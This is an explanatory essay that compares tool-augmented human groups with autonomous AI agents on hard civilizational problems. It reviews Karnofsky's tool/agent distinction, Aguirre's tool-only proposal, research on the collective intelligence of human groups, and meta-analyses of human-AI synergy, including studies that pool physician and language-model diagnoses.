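# Can human groups with AI tools match autonomous AI agents on civilization's hardest problems?

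## What is being compared, and what would count as a match

Tool AI is a proposal to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that answer questions and run calculations on request, while people make the decisions. The alternative is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a person, without supervision. Several of the largest AI companies have declared AGI their goal. If the supporters of Tool AI are right, groups of people with good tools could deal with pandemics, climate change and the hazards of AI itself without AGI. Whether they are right depends partly on how such groups compare with the autonomous systems that companies have built so far.

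### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the distinction between AI tools and agents in May 2012 while assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity that hoped to make superhuman AI safe by giving it the right goals. Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute assumed such an AI would have goals, and offered Google Maps as a counterexample. The software works out many routes, scores each one on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The user does the driving, and can change the settings, take another road or stay at home.

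Karnofsky then reduced the difference to two short programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then reports A to the user, along with its likely intermediate results and other actions that would also score high on P, while the agent carries out A. Programmers can build the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution, as they can in most software. The tool version has no instruction to maximize P in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect its report to deceive anyone, and thought an AGI in tool mode would be "far more safe" than the same AGI acting as an agent.

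One objection was that a program has to gather data before it can score anything, and gathering data is already a kind of action. Karnofsky answered, in a piece reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, that a tool works from fixed data, though it might take a few simple actions that people have approved beforehand, such as querying a search service. If more data would help, the tool can propose collecting it, and people decide whether to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied in June 2012. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, he listed several ways in which a tool would be about as hard to specify and make safe as an agent. Other critics have argued that competition would turn tools into agents.

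Karnofsky drew his examples from the software of the day, including search engines, a chess program, and IBM's quiz-playing system Watson. Systems built on language models now cover much of the range between a route planner and an autonomous machine, so the comparison needs more precise terms. A tool is an AI system that answers or computes when asked and leaves the choice and the action to people. A narrow tool does one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures or proving theorems. A general assistant is a chatbot that helps with almost any task but acts only on request. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions without a person approving each one. The same language model can be an assistant in one product and an agent in another, depending on the software around it. The human side of the comparison is a tool-augmented collective, a group of people who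 use tools but make the decisions themselves.

### The case for stopping at tools

The fullest recent argument for a tool-only path is *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. *Keep the Future Human* describes AI systems by their autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre regards systems that are strong in only one of these as the least troublesome. Examples are a bot that bids in auctions, which has little besides autonomy; AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else; and a small language model, which is general but not very capable. Two strong properties together make a system more useful and more dangerous, and all three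 together, at or above the level of the best human experts, make AGI. Aguirre would have governments stop development short of AGI, with caps on computing power and strict liability for developers.

*Keep the Future Human*'s chapter *Engineering the future* describes what should be built on the safe side of that line. Aguirre asks for two kinds of control. First, people must stay at the center of what the system does and make the important decisions. Second, to the extent that the system acts by itself, its makers must guarantee that its scope is limited, giving a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure, as engineers do for other safety-critical machines. Aguirre hopes that formal proof will eventually provide such guarantees for complicated programs, though when the essay appeared it worked for short programs and simple properties. Tools can still do harm under these controls,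 and Aguirre compares them to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger.

Aguirre's boldest claim is that tools can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". The main evidence is that many of the most capable systems are already narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023. Aguirre argues that medicine has plenty of biologists and chemists, who need better instruments more than replacements. Aguirre concedes that some cures would arrive later and calls this "a real cost", but thinks the delay is worth accepting because humanity can still build AGI later if someone finds a safe way, but cannot undo a disaster.

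AlphaFold is good evidence that a narrow system can far outperform people where there is plenty of data and a clear right answer. It is much weaker evidence about problems that lack both, which include climate change and antibiotic resistance, going by Aguirre's own account. These are coordination problems, in which nearly everyone would be better off if all parties acted, but any party that acted first would lose too much. Aguirre suggests that AI could model the incentives and help the parties commit, but this is still a hope, since such tools hardly existed in 2025.

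The boundary between tools and autonomous agents is also hard to draw. *Keep the Future Human* concedes in a footnote that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Aguirre's category of Tool AI is itself rather wide. The examples in the essay's table of terms range from data-analysis platforms to "competent but narrow and controllable agents". Karnofsky would not have counted those agents as tools.

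The same year, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes research on emerging technologies, published a scenario in which developers take this path, scaling up controllable systems with limited agency, and obtain many of the benefits that people usually expect from AGI. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviews with economists, neuroscientists, AI researchers and others, including Aguirre. The scenario runs to 2035, and the institute offers it for criticism, without predicting or endorsing it. According to the scenario, nearly every expert interviewed preferred such a future, at least for the near term. A reader of the launch post pointed out that only one of 39 votes in an informal poll on the same forum had gone to banning AI agents. A member of the project replied that the experts had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim arrangement and might have reacted differently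 to a permanent one.

### Groups as a form of intelligence

Karnofsky and Aguirre focus mainly on the machine. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had asked how capable the group could become. Bostrom's term is collective superintelligence, which the EA Forum's entry defines as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. The smaller intellects may be people, machines or both. Katja Grace's reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, contrasts this with two other forms. A speed superintelligence thinks as a person does, only much faster, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice at any speed. The collective form works best on tasks that split into parts many workers can do at once. Its builders can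 improve it by adding members or organizing them better.

Bostrom treats networks and organizations as a real route to superintelligence. *SRG 4*, the reading guide to that part of his book, lists what moves them along this route: better communication channels, aligned incentives, less bureaucratic failure, and mechanisms that combine what different people know. Organizations are already improving gradually in these ways. But according to the guide's recap of the argument, most routes probably end in machine superintelligence, and the diagram in *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* has arrows from networks and organizations to the development of AI and of brain emulation. On this view, better-organized people would also get better at building the machines that overtake them.

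The reasons to expect machines to overtake humans are mostly physical. *Superintelligence 5* gives Bostrom's figures: electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. Programs can also be copied with their skills intact, and the copies can share memories and goals, which makes them much easier to organize. Grace adds that one person working ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Companies and governments are slow even compared with their own employees. This suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything. Grace considers one exception, which is that members of a group bring different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast system might vary its approach too. Experiments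 can address how much that diversity is worth and whether AI systems can reproduce it.

Bostrom also distinguished intelligence from wisdom, which he defined as "the ability to get the important things approximately right". In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's*, he says the definition of collective superintelligence does not imply that a more collectively intelligent society is better off or wiser. A group could become very good at solving the problems it sets itself and still choose the wrong problems.

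### Hard problems and the work they need

*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), by Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, explains why public problems resist the methods that work in science and engineering. It contrasts "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or forcing checkmate in five moves, with "wicked" ones. Someone with a tame problem can write it down completely and can tell when they have solved it. A wicked problem has no final statement because any description of it already favors some remedy. A person who sees poverty as a lack of income will propose something different from a person who sees it as a lack of skills. Work on a wicked problem stops when money, time or patience runs out. People can judge its solutions as better or worse but not as correct, and the effects last for decades. Planners also cannot practice, because every motorway or school reform changes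 the lives of the people who get it.

A hard civilizational problem is a wicked problem that affects most of humanity, has no agreed test of success, and needs many parties to act. Pandemics and climate change qualify, but an open question in mathematics does not, however difficult it is, because a valid proof would settle it. Hard problems do contain tame ones, such as whether a vaccine prevents infection, which a trial can answer.

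This makes a direct comparison of people and agents impossible, because nobody can give climate change to a thousand human groups and a thousand teams of agents and compare the results. Researchers can instead compare them on parts of the work, which is broadly of four kinds. With antibiotic resistance, for example, somebody has to foresee where resistant strains will spread and what a limit on antibiotics in farming would do. Somebody has to invent new drugs, quicker diagnostic tests and ways of paying companies for medicines that doctors should use sparingly. Governments, farmers and manufacturers have to agree on who gives up what. Then regulators, factories, clinics and inspectors have to carry out the plans. The four kinds of work overlap, and a failure in one sends people back to another, as when governments have to renegotiate a treaty that nobody enforces.

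They also differ in how easily they can be measured. Researchers can eventually check most forecasts against events, and they can test a molecule in a laboratory. Agreements are harder to grade because researchers can count how many people endorse a text, but a widely endorsed policy can still be bad. Carrying out plans is the hardest to study by experiment, so the evidence there comes mainly from history.

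### Three tests

Studies of people working with AI often report that the combination "helps", which can mean any of three results. Let P be the score of a group of people working unaided, T the score of the AI tool with nobody correcting it, and PT the group's score when using the tool.

Augmentation means that people with the tool (PT) do better than people alone (P). Synergy means that PT does better than both P and the tool alone (T). Suppose a group alone scores 60 out of 100, the tool alone scores 80, and the two together score 70. This is augmentation without synergy, because the group improved with the tool but made the tool's answers worse. Evidence of augmentation can be enough for a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors the software. To decide whether the doctors should be able to overrule it, the hospital needs to know whether there is synergy.

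A group matches agents if PT is at least as high as A, the score that agents reach with the same time and money. Synergy does not guarantee this, because T measures a tool that answers and stops, whereas an agent can search, test its result, find the mistake and try again for hours. A group that scores 85 with a tool that scores 80 alone shows synergy but loses to agents that score 95. A group can also match agents without synergy. People who score 75 with the same tool fail the synergy test, but they match agents that lose track of a long task and score 70.

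The condition about time and money matters a great deal in this comparison. A panel of experts may need three months and a budget for salaries, and the same sum could pay for a great many copies of an agent, each run many times. A comparison that gives both sides one attempt at one question leaves out this advantage. Equal budgets are easiest to define for foreseeing and inventing. For agreeing and carrying out, agents may draft the treaty or plan the vaccination campaign, but for now governments still have to sign and people still have to get vaccinated, so some of the delay affects both sides. A shortfall doesn't by itself defeat the case for tools. Aguirre expects to lose something by forgoing AGI and argues that the safety is worth it, so the size of the gap matters at least as much as whether there is one.

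Agents have become hard to match. As of December 2026, agents working alone or in large teams often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Success in software is fairly clear to test, because an agent can run the program, see where it fails and correct it. Civilization's hardest problems lack such a test, so a strong record in software doesn't show how well agents would do at the rest of the work on them.

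Most recent studies give people a general assistant, usually a commercial chatbot, rather than only narrow tools. Good results with a chatbot support a tool-only path that permits general assistants, but they are little evidence about a stricter path that permits only protein predictors, theorem provers and statistical models. Permitting general assistants is also closer to the danger Aguirre describes, since a strong assistant already combines generality with intelligence and lacks only autonomy, which a developer can add with some surrounding software. Bad results don't necessarily apply to the stricter path either, because people who accept a chatbot's fluent mistakes might do better with a narrow tool that gives a number and a known margin of error.

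## Why some groups of people perform better than others

The success of a group using AI tools depends on how well its members work together as well as on the tools. Groups with similar members can achieve very different results, and psychologists disagree about why. If members' individual abilities explain most of the difference, the best way to strengthen a group is to recruit able people and give them good software. If how members share work and information matters more, better organization could improve the group in ways that better tools would not.

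### Measuring the intelligence of a group

*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) applied the methods of individual intelligence testing to groups. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern with a single statistical factor called general intelligence. The researchers wanted to know whether groups that do well on one task also tend to do well on others.

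The researchers first studied 40 groups of three people, who worked together for up to five hours. Each group brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made joint moral judgments, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. They scored every group on each task and calculated the correlation between scores on each pair of tasks. The average correlation was 0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Groups that did well on one task were therefore somewhat more likely to do well on the others.

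Factor analysis then finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of the difference between groups as possible. If k tasks all correlate with one another at the same value r, the share it accounts for is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. Five unrelated tasks would give 20%, no more than each task contributes by itself. Five tasks that correlate at 0.28 would give about 42%. Woolley and colleagues found 43% for the first factor and only 18% for the next; in tests of individual intelligence, the first factor typically accounts for 30–50%. This first factor is the collective intelligence factor, and the weighted sum gives each group a score on it.

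To test whether the collective intelligence score predicted performance on a task not used to calculate it, each group also played checkers against a computer. The score correlated with the checkers results at 0.52, which means the two shared about 27% of their variation (0.52 squared). The members' average IQ correlated with the results at only 0.18 and the highest member's IQ at 0.13, and with 40 groups neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Results were similar in a second study, of 152 groups, which used an architectural design problem instead of checkers. Among people who worked on the design problem alone, those with higher IQs did better, but a group's average IQ did not significantly predict how well the group did.

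Across the two studies combined, groups' collective intelligence scores had a correlation of 0.15 with average IQ and 0.26 with social sensitivity, which was measured by a test in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person is feeling. The proportion of women correlated with the score at 0.23, largely because women scored higher on the eyes test. Among the groups that wore badges to record who was speaking, those with less even speaking turns tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.41). Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict the score.

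*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), by several of the same researchers, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. How the members collaborated was the strongest predictor of a group's score, followed by their individual skill and then the group's composition. The press release, *Collective intelligence can be predicted and quantified, new study finds* (2021), describes collaboration as about twice as important as skill. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) also found the factor in groups that communicated only by text, where it accounted for 41% of the variation among groups, compared with 49% face to face. The eyes test predicted the scores of the text-only groups equally well, so it probably measures more than skill at reading faces.

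These results are encouraging for a tool-only path. Woolley and colleagues thought it should be much easier to raise a group's intelligence than a person's, and wondered whether better electronic collaboration tools could do it.

### How much the factor explains

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, doubted that a general factor exists. They reanalyzed six samples from four published studies and found that some tasks correlated weakly or even negatively. They attributed much of the apparent factor to groups that made little effort. If five of 40 groups are bored and rush through every task, they will score near the bottom on all of them, which will make the tasks correlate even if the other 35 groups show no consistent ability. The resulting score would still predict success at checkers, because the bored groups would play checkers badly too.

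Other critics think the factor is mostly the members' own intelligence. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) cites experiments by Bates and Gupta in which average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. Woolley and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.15, which would put the share at about 2%. It is hard to see how both figures could hold for groups in general.

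Rowe and other co-authors had earlier combined the studies that tested whether a group's collective intelligence score predicts its performance on other tasks. Rowe and colleagues report that the average correlation was 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation, far below the 27% in the checkers experiment. The correlation for average IQ was even lower, at 0.06, but this figure came from only five samples. The reviewers thought it premature to conclude that collective intelligence matters more than individual intelligence, because there were few independent studies and many had weak methods.

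The factor's defenders replied to Crede and Howardson, first in Woolley, Kim and Malone's *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018) and then with the pooled analysis by Riedl and colleagues. In the pooled data, the average correlation between tasks was 0.27 and the factor accounted for 44% of the variation. These figures almost exactly match the 2010 result, so that result is unlikely to be a fluke of a small sample. The analysis is a weaker answer to the charge of selective evidence. As Rowe and colleagues point out, all 22 studies were the team's own and used its own set of tests. The analysis left out the published studies that used other tests, most of which had reached different conclusions.

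The defenders have since refined the theory. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) found that a hierarchical model, which keeps the general factor but adds three below it for collective memory, attention and reasoning, fits better than the alternatives they tried. It fits especially well in established groups, whose members have had time to learn who knows what and who is working on what. They thereby concede something to the critics, since a group could be strong in one respect and weak in another. But they used the same 22 studies, so their analysis doesn't show whether other teams would find the same thing.

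In an independent test, Rowe and colleagues gave a different set of tasks to 85 students in 29 groups and found two factors, which resemble the distinction in individual testing between acquired knowledge and reasoning on the spot. Both individual and collective measures correlated with the students' marks on real group assignments, at 0.40 to 0.47. The two-factor structure is uncertain with only 29 groups, but the correlation with real coursework is more useful than another correlation with a laboratory game.

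Groups probably differ in some general way, since even the sceptical review found that the score weakly predicts performance on other tasks. But a correlation of 0.26 is much too weak for choosing which group should plan a pandemic response. The case for social sensitivity is also weaker than it first appeared. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) notes that most people without a relevant clinical condition score near the top of the eyes test, so the test does little to distinguish between them.

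### What groups lose by working together

A group achieves less than it could whenever its members coordinate badly or don't try hard. Psychologists call this shortfall process loss. People may put in less effort when others will share the blame, or keep quiet about a doubt to avoid an argument. Some losses occur even when everybody is willing and able.

A group can choose badly when its members don't share what they know. Suppose three officials must choose between vaccination plans A and B. All three know the same two advantages of A, and each knows a different advantage of B. B has three advantages in total, but each official sees only one of them, so if they vote without discussion, they will all choose A. They can discover that B is better only by telling one another what they know, and a unanimous group has little reason to keep talking. This is one reason equal speaking turns could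 help, since the quietest member may know a fact the others lack.

Talking takes time, however, and the number of pairs who could talk grows faster than the group. In a group of n people, each can talk to n − 1 others, but n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. A committee of five has 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. A group of 50 has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225, more than 120 times as many for ten times as many people.

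Large organizations avoid most of this communication by limiting who talks to whom. If the 50 people split into ten teams of five, there are 100 links inside the teams. If each team has a leader who talks to the other nine leaders, that adds 45 links, for a total of 145. But what one team learns then reaches another only if a leader thinks it's worth passing on, which brings back the problem of unshared information. A team of AI agents has as many possible links as a human team of the same size, but each exchange takes much less time.

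### When a group beats its best member

A group is worth forming if its members gain more from sharing the work than they lose. Researchers study this by comparing groups with people who work alone, where neither uses AI. A group shows weak synergy if it outperforms the average individual and strong synergy if it outperforms the best one. Earlier experiments often found weak synergy but rarely found strong synergy.

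In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) suspected that whether groups do better than people working alone depends on how complex the task is. They asked people to assign students to rooms, satisfying the students' preferences as well as possible without breaking rules such as "C and F can't live in the same room". The easiest version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and the hardest had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. In the first round, 1,200 people tried a few of these problems alone. Of these, 828 came back for a second round, 591 in groups of three with a text chat and 237 alone. The researchers then drew imaginary groups of three from those who had worked alone in the second round and picked the member of each group who had done best in the first.

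At every level of complexity, the real groups found better solutions than the average individual but slightly worse ones than the highest scorer. The groups were slower than the fastest individuals on the simplest problems and equally fast on the most complex. Measured by score divided by time, they were less efficient than the best individuals on simple problems but more efficient on the most complex.

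Almaatouq and colleagues could see how groups spent their time because the software recorded every move. Groups kept exploring after they had found their best solution, and took longer to agree that they were finished. The time lost this way was about the same on easy and hard problems, but the time saved by reaching the best solution sooner grew with complexity until it exceeded the loss. In 14% of cases, groups submitted a worse solution than the best one they had found, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals.

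This is a rather limited kind of strong group synergy. The efficiency measure counts elapsed time, so a group of three that finishes as fast as one person has used three times the labor. With equal budgets, which a comparison with agents should use, the group's advantage may well disappear. The experimenters also ranked the problems by how long a computer program took to find the best possible answer. A group with that program wouldn't need to search for a solution and could spend its time checking whether the preferences and rules were right.

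The same experiment casts doubt on the idea that social skill matters more than ability. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance*, compared the 196 groups with complete data and found that the members' average skill at room problems had three times the effect of their social perceptiveness on the group's score. Skill was nearly 12 times as important for predicting the scores of groups not used to fit the model. Part of the disagreement with Woolley and colleagues may come from what each team measured, since a trial at a particular job predicts whether somebody can do it much better than a general IQ test does. Even so, the best of 100 statistical models explained only 45% of the variation between groups.

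Groups do not always have an advantage on complex tasks. In *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020), people identified species in images either alone or in pairs, and on complex versions the pairs could lose more from coordinating than they gained. Perhaps this is because a single image is hard to divide between two people, whereas they can move different students at the same time. Training improved the performance of both individuals and pairs.

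A much broader experiment supports the view that the type of task matters. Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Task Space*, described 102 tasks from earlier studies along 24 dimensions, then tested 20 of them at three levels of complexity with 1,231 participants, who worked alone or in groups of three or six. Groups ranged from doing three times worse than the best individual to doing 60% better. The 24 dimensions predicted the outcome on new tasks better than traditional task categories did. According to MIT Sloan's *How can managers best design teams and tasks?* (2026), the task accounted for about 40–43% of the variation. Teams tended to do better on tasks with a well-defined outcome, and individuals on creative or open-ended ones.

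This result is discouraging for hard civilizational problems because they have no agreed test of success, but it applies more to some parts of the work than to others. A team checking the safety data on a vaccine has a clear job, and the evidence suggests that it could gain from working together. People looking for a new way to pay for antibiotics might do better to work separately first and compare ideas afterwards.

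### Changing how a group works

Some process losses are avoidable. Meslec and colleagues (2014), in *When none of us perform better than all of us together*, had 333 students rank 15 items by importance for survival, first alone and then in groups of about four. Some groups learned by analogy, rather than direct instruction, to look for the member with the best answer. On average, these groups scored 3.05 points better than their best member, while groups in two comparison conditions scored 2.47 and 1.36 points worse than theirs. Scores varied widely within each condition, so the method was far from reliable, but it cost almost nothing and needed no technology.

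The evidence on software is less encouraging. In *Speaking out of turn*, an experiment on pairs, video conferencing reduced both vocal synchrony (how closely the partners' voices move together) and collective intelligence. Richer communication channels can apparently disrupt habits that help people work together. In the room problems, Almaatouq and colleagues found that groups that exchanged more messages took longer and did not score higher. Groups whose members alternated their moves more often finished faster but did not score higher either.

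These last two findings are correlations, as is the original link between equal speaking turns and collective intelligence. A program that prompts quiet members to speak might help, but it would do nothing if groups talk more equally because they are already working well. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest two more direct fixes, though the experiment tested neither. Software could store a group's best solution so that it isn't lost, and a leader with the power to end the discussion could save time spent reaching consensus. Both would leave the thinking to people, whereas AI advice on the problem itself can improve or worsen their answers.

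### From hours to decades

Work on climate change or pandemics lasts for decades, but almost all of these experiments lasted minutes or hours. Even the tasks researchers label complex are small. In *Better together?* (2026), a follow-up to the room experiments, the high-complexity problem had nine students, six rooms and eight rules. Participants rated the mental effort at about 5 out of 9.

Short experiments may underestimate people, because colleagues who work together for years can learn whose judgment to trust on which subject. The three-factor model's better fit in established groups suggests that such learning matters. But experiments also make groups look more capable than they are, because experimenters choose the problem, supply the information and score the answer, while people working on a wicked problem have to argue about all three. Rowe and colleagues cite a review which found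 that the general factor held for well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles, but split into several factors for tasks involving planning, creativity or conflict. A group that excels at puzzles may therefore be only average at negotiating.

Members of laboratory groups also share a single score, so they want the same result. Governments negotiating over emissions want different results, and giving everyone an equal turn to speak won't persuade a country that depends on coal exports to give up the income. The experiments are a better guide to small teams with a shared goal and a defined task, such as a panel with a month to choose between designs for a vaccine trial.

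## What people gain from an AI tool, and when they make its answers worse

An AI tool gives a group another source of answers, but people still have to decide when to trust the tool. When they decide badly, they lose part of its benefit. How much they lose depends on whether the people or the tool are better at the task, and on how the group combines their answers.

### How people can improve and still hold the tool back

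*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 55% of the time, little better than guessing, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People who saw the AI's prediction before deciding were right 69% of the time. This was augmentation without synergy, since people with the AI scored 14 percentage points higher than people alone but 4 points lower than the AI alone.

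The same experimenters also asked people to identify birds in photographs, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. People alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%, so the combination showed both augmentation and synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do when they disagree with an AI, using ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. On average, the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong in about 21 of every 100 cases, and the reverse was true in about 13. People switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where they should have, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where they should have.

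These figures show how advice can help people who still do worse than the adviser. Over 100 cases, people gain about 7 correct answers by switching to the AI's answer (34% of 21) and lose about 3 (20% of 13), for a net gain of 4 or 5. Following the AI every time would have gained them 21 and lost them 13, for a net gain of 8. A person who could always tell good advice from bad would gain all 21 and lose none, finishing with 13 more correct answers than the AI. Berger and colleagues conclude that people use the advice too little and can't distinguish correct from incorrect advice well enough.

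### The average over hundreds of experiments

In the largest summary of such experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, October 2026) combined 1,955 effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text or images. They measured each effect by Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it.

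Only 171 of the effects, from 54 experiments, included a score for the AI alone. In these, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. The plausible range is 0.18 to 0.52, so the loss is very unlikely to be zero. Most of the other experiments couldn't have detected such a loss because the AI wasn't tested alone.

The 2024 analysis had found much the same, with a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against the better partner. It covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI that classify or predict. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on one generation of technology. In the 2024 analysis, the result also depended on which partner was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination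 fell short of it by 0.54. Synergy therefore becomes less likely as AI improves, since people will be better on fewer tasks.

How the work is organized seems to matter too. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after the AI gave its input. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the job in advance. They showed a small average gain over the better of the two working alone, but with so few results, that could easily have been chance. In the newer analysis, combinations did better on both augmentation and synergy when people and AI divided the labor. This finding compares ways of working, so it doesn't establish that teams with divided labor beat the AI alone. In drug development, for example, dividing the labor might mean that a program ranks a million molecules and chemists decide which of the top fifty are practical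 to make.

Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result on divided labor as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments. Studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and the researchers compared many features without correcting for the chance that one would look important by luck. They also warn that results varied enormously between experiments, so the averages are weak evidence about any particular use. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

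The direction of the loss against the better partner is somewhat more certain than its size. When the researchers removed eight unusual experiments, the loss shrank from 0.35 to 0.20. The comparison also slightly overstates the loss when people and AI are about equally good, because choosing the higher of two measured scores favors whichever partner scored well by chance. On the other hand, the analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the AI systems in it are weaker than those available in late 2026.

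AI agents carried out the analysis. They searched 15,495 records, read the papers and extracted the numbers, and will repeat the work as new studies come out. Vaccaro and colleagues set the rules and checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. A second AI agent, built on a different company's model, found no incorrect averages or sample sizes in 30 papers, but the researchers note that different models may make similar errors.

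Experimental design may explain some of the missing synergy. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that most never gave participants a good chance to learn when the AI was reliable. When participants got both the AI's explanations and feedback on the right answers, people working with AI tended to outperform the better of the two working alone. When they got explanations without feedback, they tended to do worse than the better of the two. Radiologists can get feedback from a biopsy within days, but an official who follows an AI's advice on climate policy may never find out whether the alternative would have been better.

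### Gains from talking to the AI

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, November 2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion. It analyzed answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. Working with a chatbot raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. People with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone.

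People improved even on questions that the chatbot could not solve by itself, so copying its answers can't explain all of the gain. On questions that both partners would probably have got wrong without help, the pair scored 4.6 percentage points higher than the more accurate partner alone. Perhaps people noticed mistakes in the chatbot's working, or a partly wrong explanation reminded them of something they knew.

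Riedl and Weidmann define synergy differently from Vaccaro and colleagues, counting any gain from the joint process that neither partner's own contribution explains. A pair can have synergy in this sense and still do worse than the AI alone. Suppose an AI solves 80 of 100 questions alone. A person working with it rejects ten of its correct answers but, by questioning it, reaches five correct answers that neither would have found alone. The pair scores 75. Riedl and Weidmann would count the five new answers as synergy, while Vaccaro and colleagues would record a loss of five because the AI alone scored 80.

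To check that their method didn't find synergy everywhere, Riedl and Weidmann applied it to 1,621 people who had received an AI's advice and explanations but could not reply. These people did better than people working alone only on questions the AI got right, and did worse on every question it got wrong. So back-and-forth conversation may let people correct an AI's mistakes, though the people who could converse with an AI had different tasks and AI systems.

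Skill at working with AI was only moderately related to skill at working alone (a correlation of 0.34). People did better with the chatbot if their messages took account of what information it had and what it still needed. This resembles the link between social sensitivity and success in human groups, and suggests that groups might choose or train members for this skill. But a language model rated the messages, and its ratings may have reflected how clearly people wrote instructions rather than this skill.

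Both chatbots date from 2024. Stronger models fail less often on exam questions of this kind, so people have fewer failures to correct. The scores for AI alone also come from chatbots, and an agent might correct some of the same failures without a person.

### Combining independent answers

A group can collect answers from people and AI separately and combine them by a fixed rule, so that people never see the AI's advice and don't have to judge it. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had made of 2,133 written medical cases. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each to rank its five most likely diagnoses.

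Software first matched different names for the same disease to a single code in a standard medical vocabulary. Each diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. The software multiplied these points by a weight that reflected how accurate the physician or model that made the list had been on other cases. Suppose every weight is 1. A physician lists lupus first, one model lists Lyme disease first and lupus second, and another model lists gout first and lupus second. Lyme disease and gout get 1 point each, and lupus gets 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, so the group's answer is lupus even though both models ranked it second.

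Groups that mixed physicians and AI models outperformed single physicians, single models, groups of physicians and groups of models, which is synergy in the strict sense. The five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians, but adding physicians still helped because people and models tended to make different mistakes. Depending on the model, the AI left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician had listed it. Models that were wrong agreed with one another more often than with physicians who were wrong, so a second model was more likely than a physician to repeat the first model's error. In mixed groups, the mistakes were scattered over many diseases, while the correct diagnosis collected points from both physicians and models.

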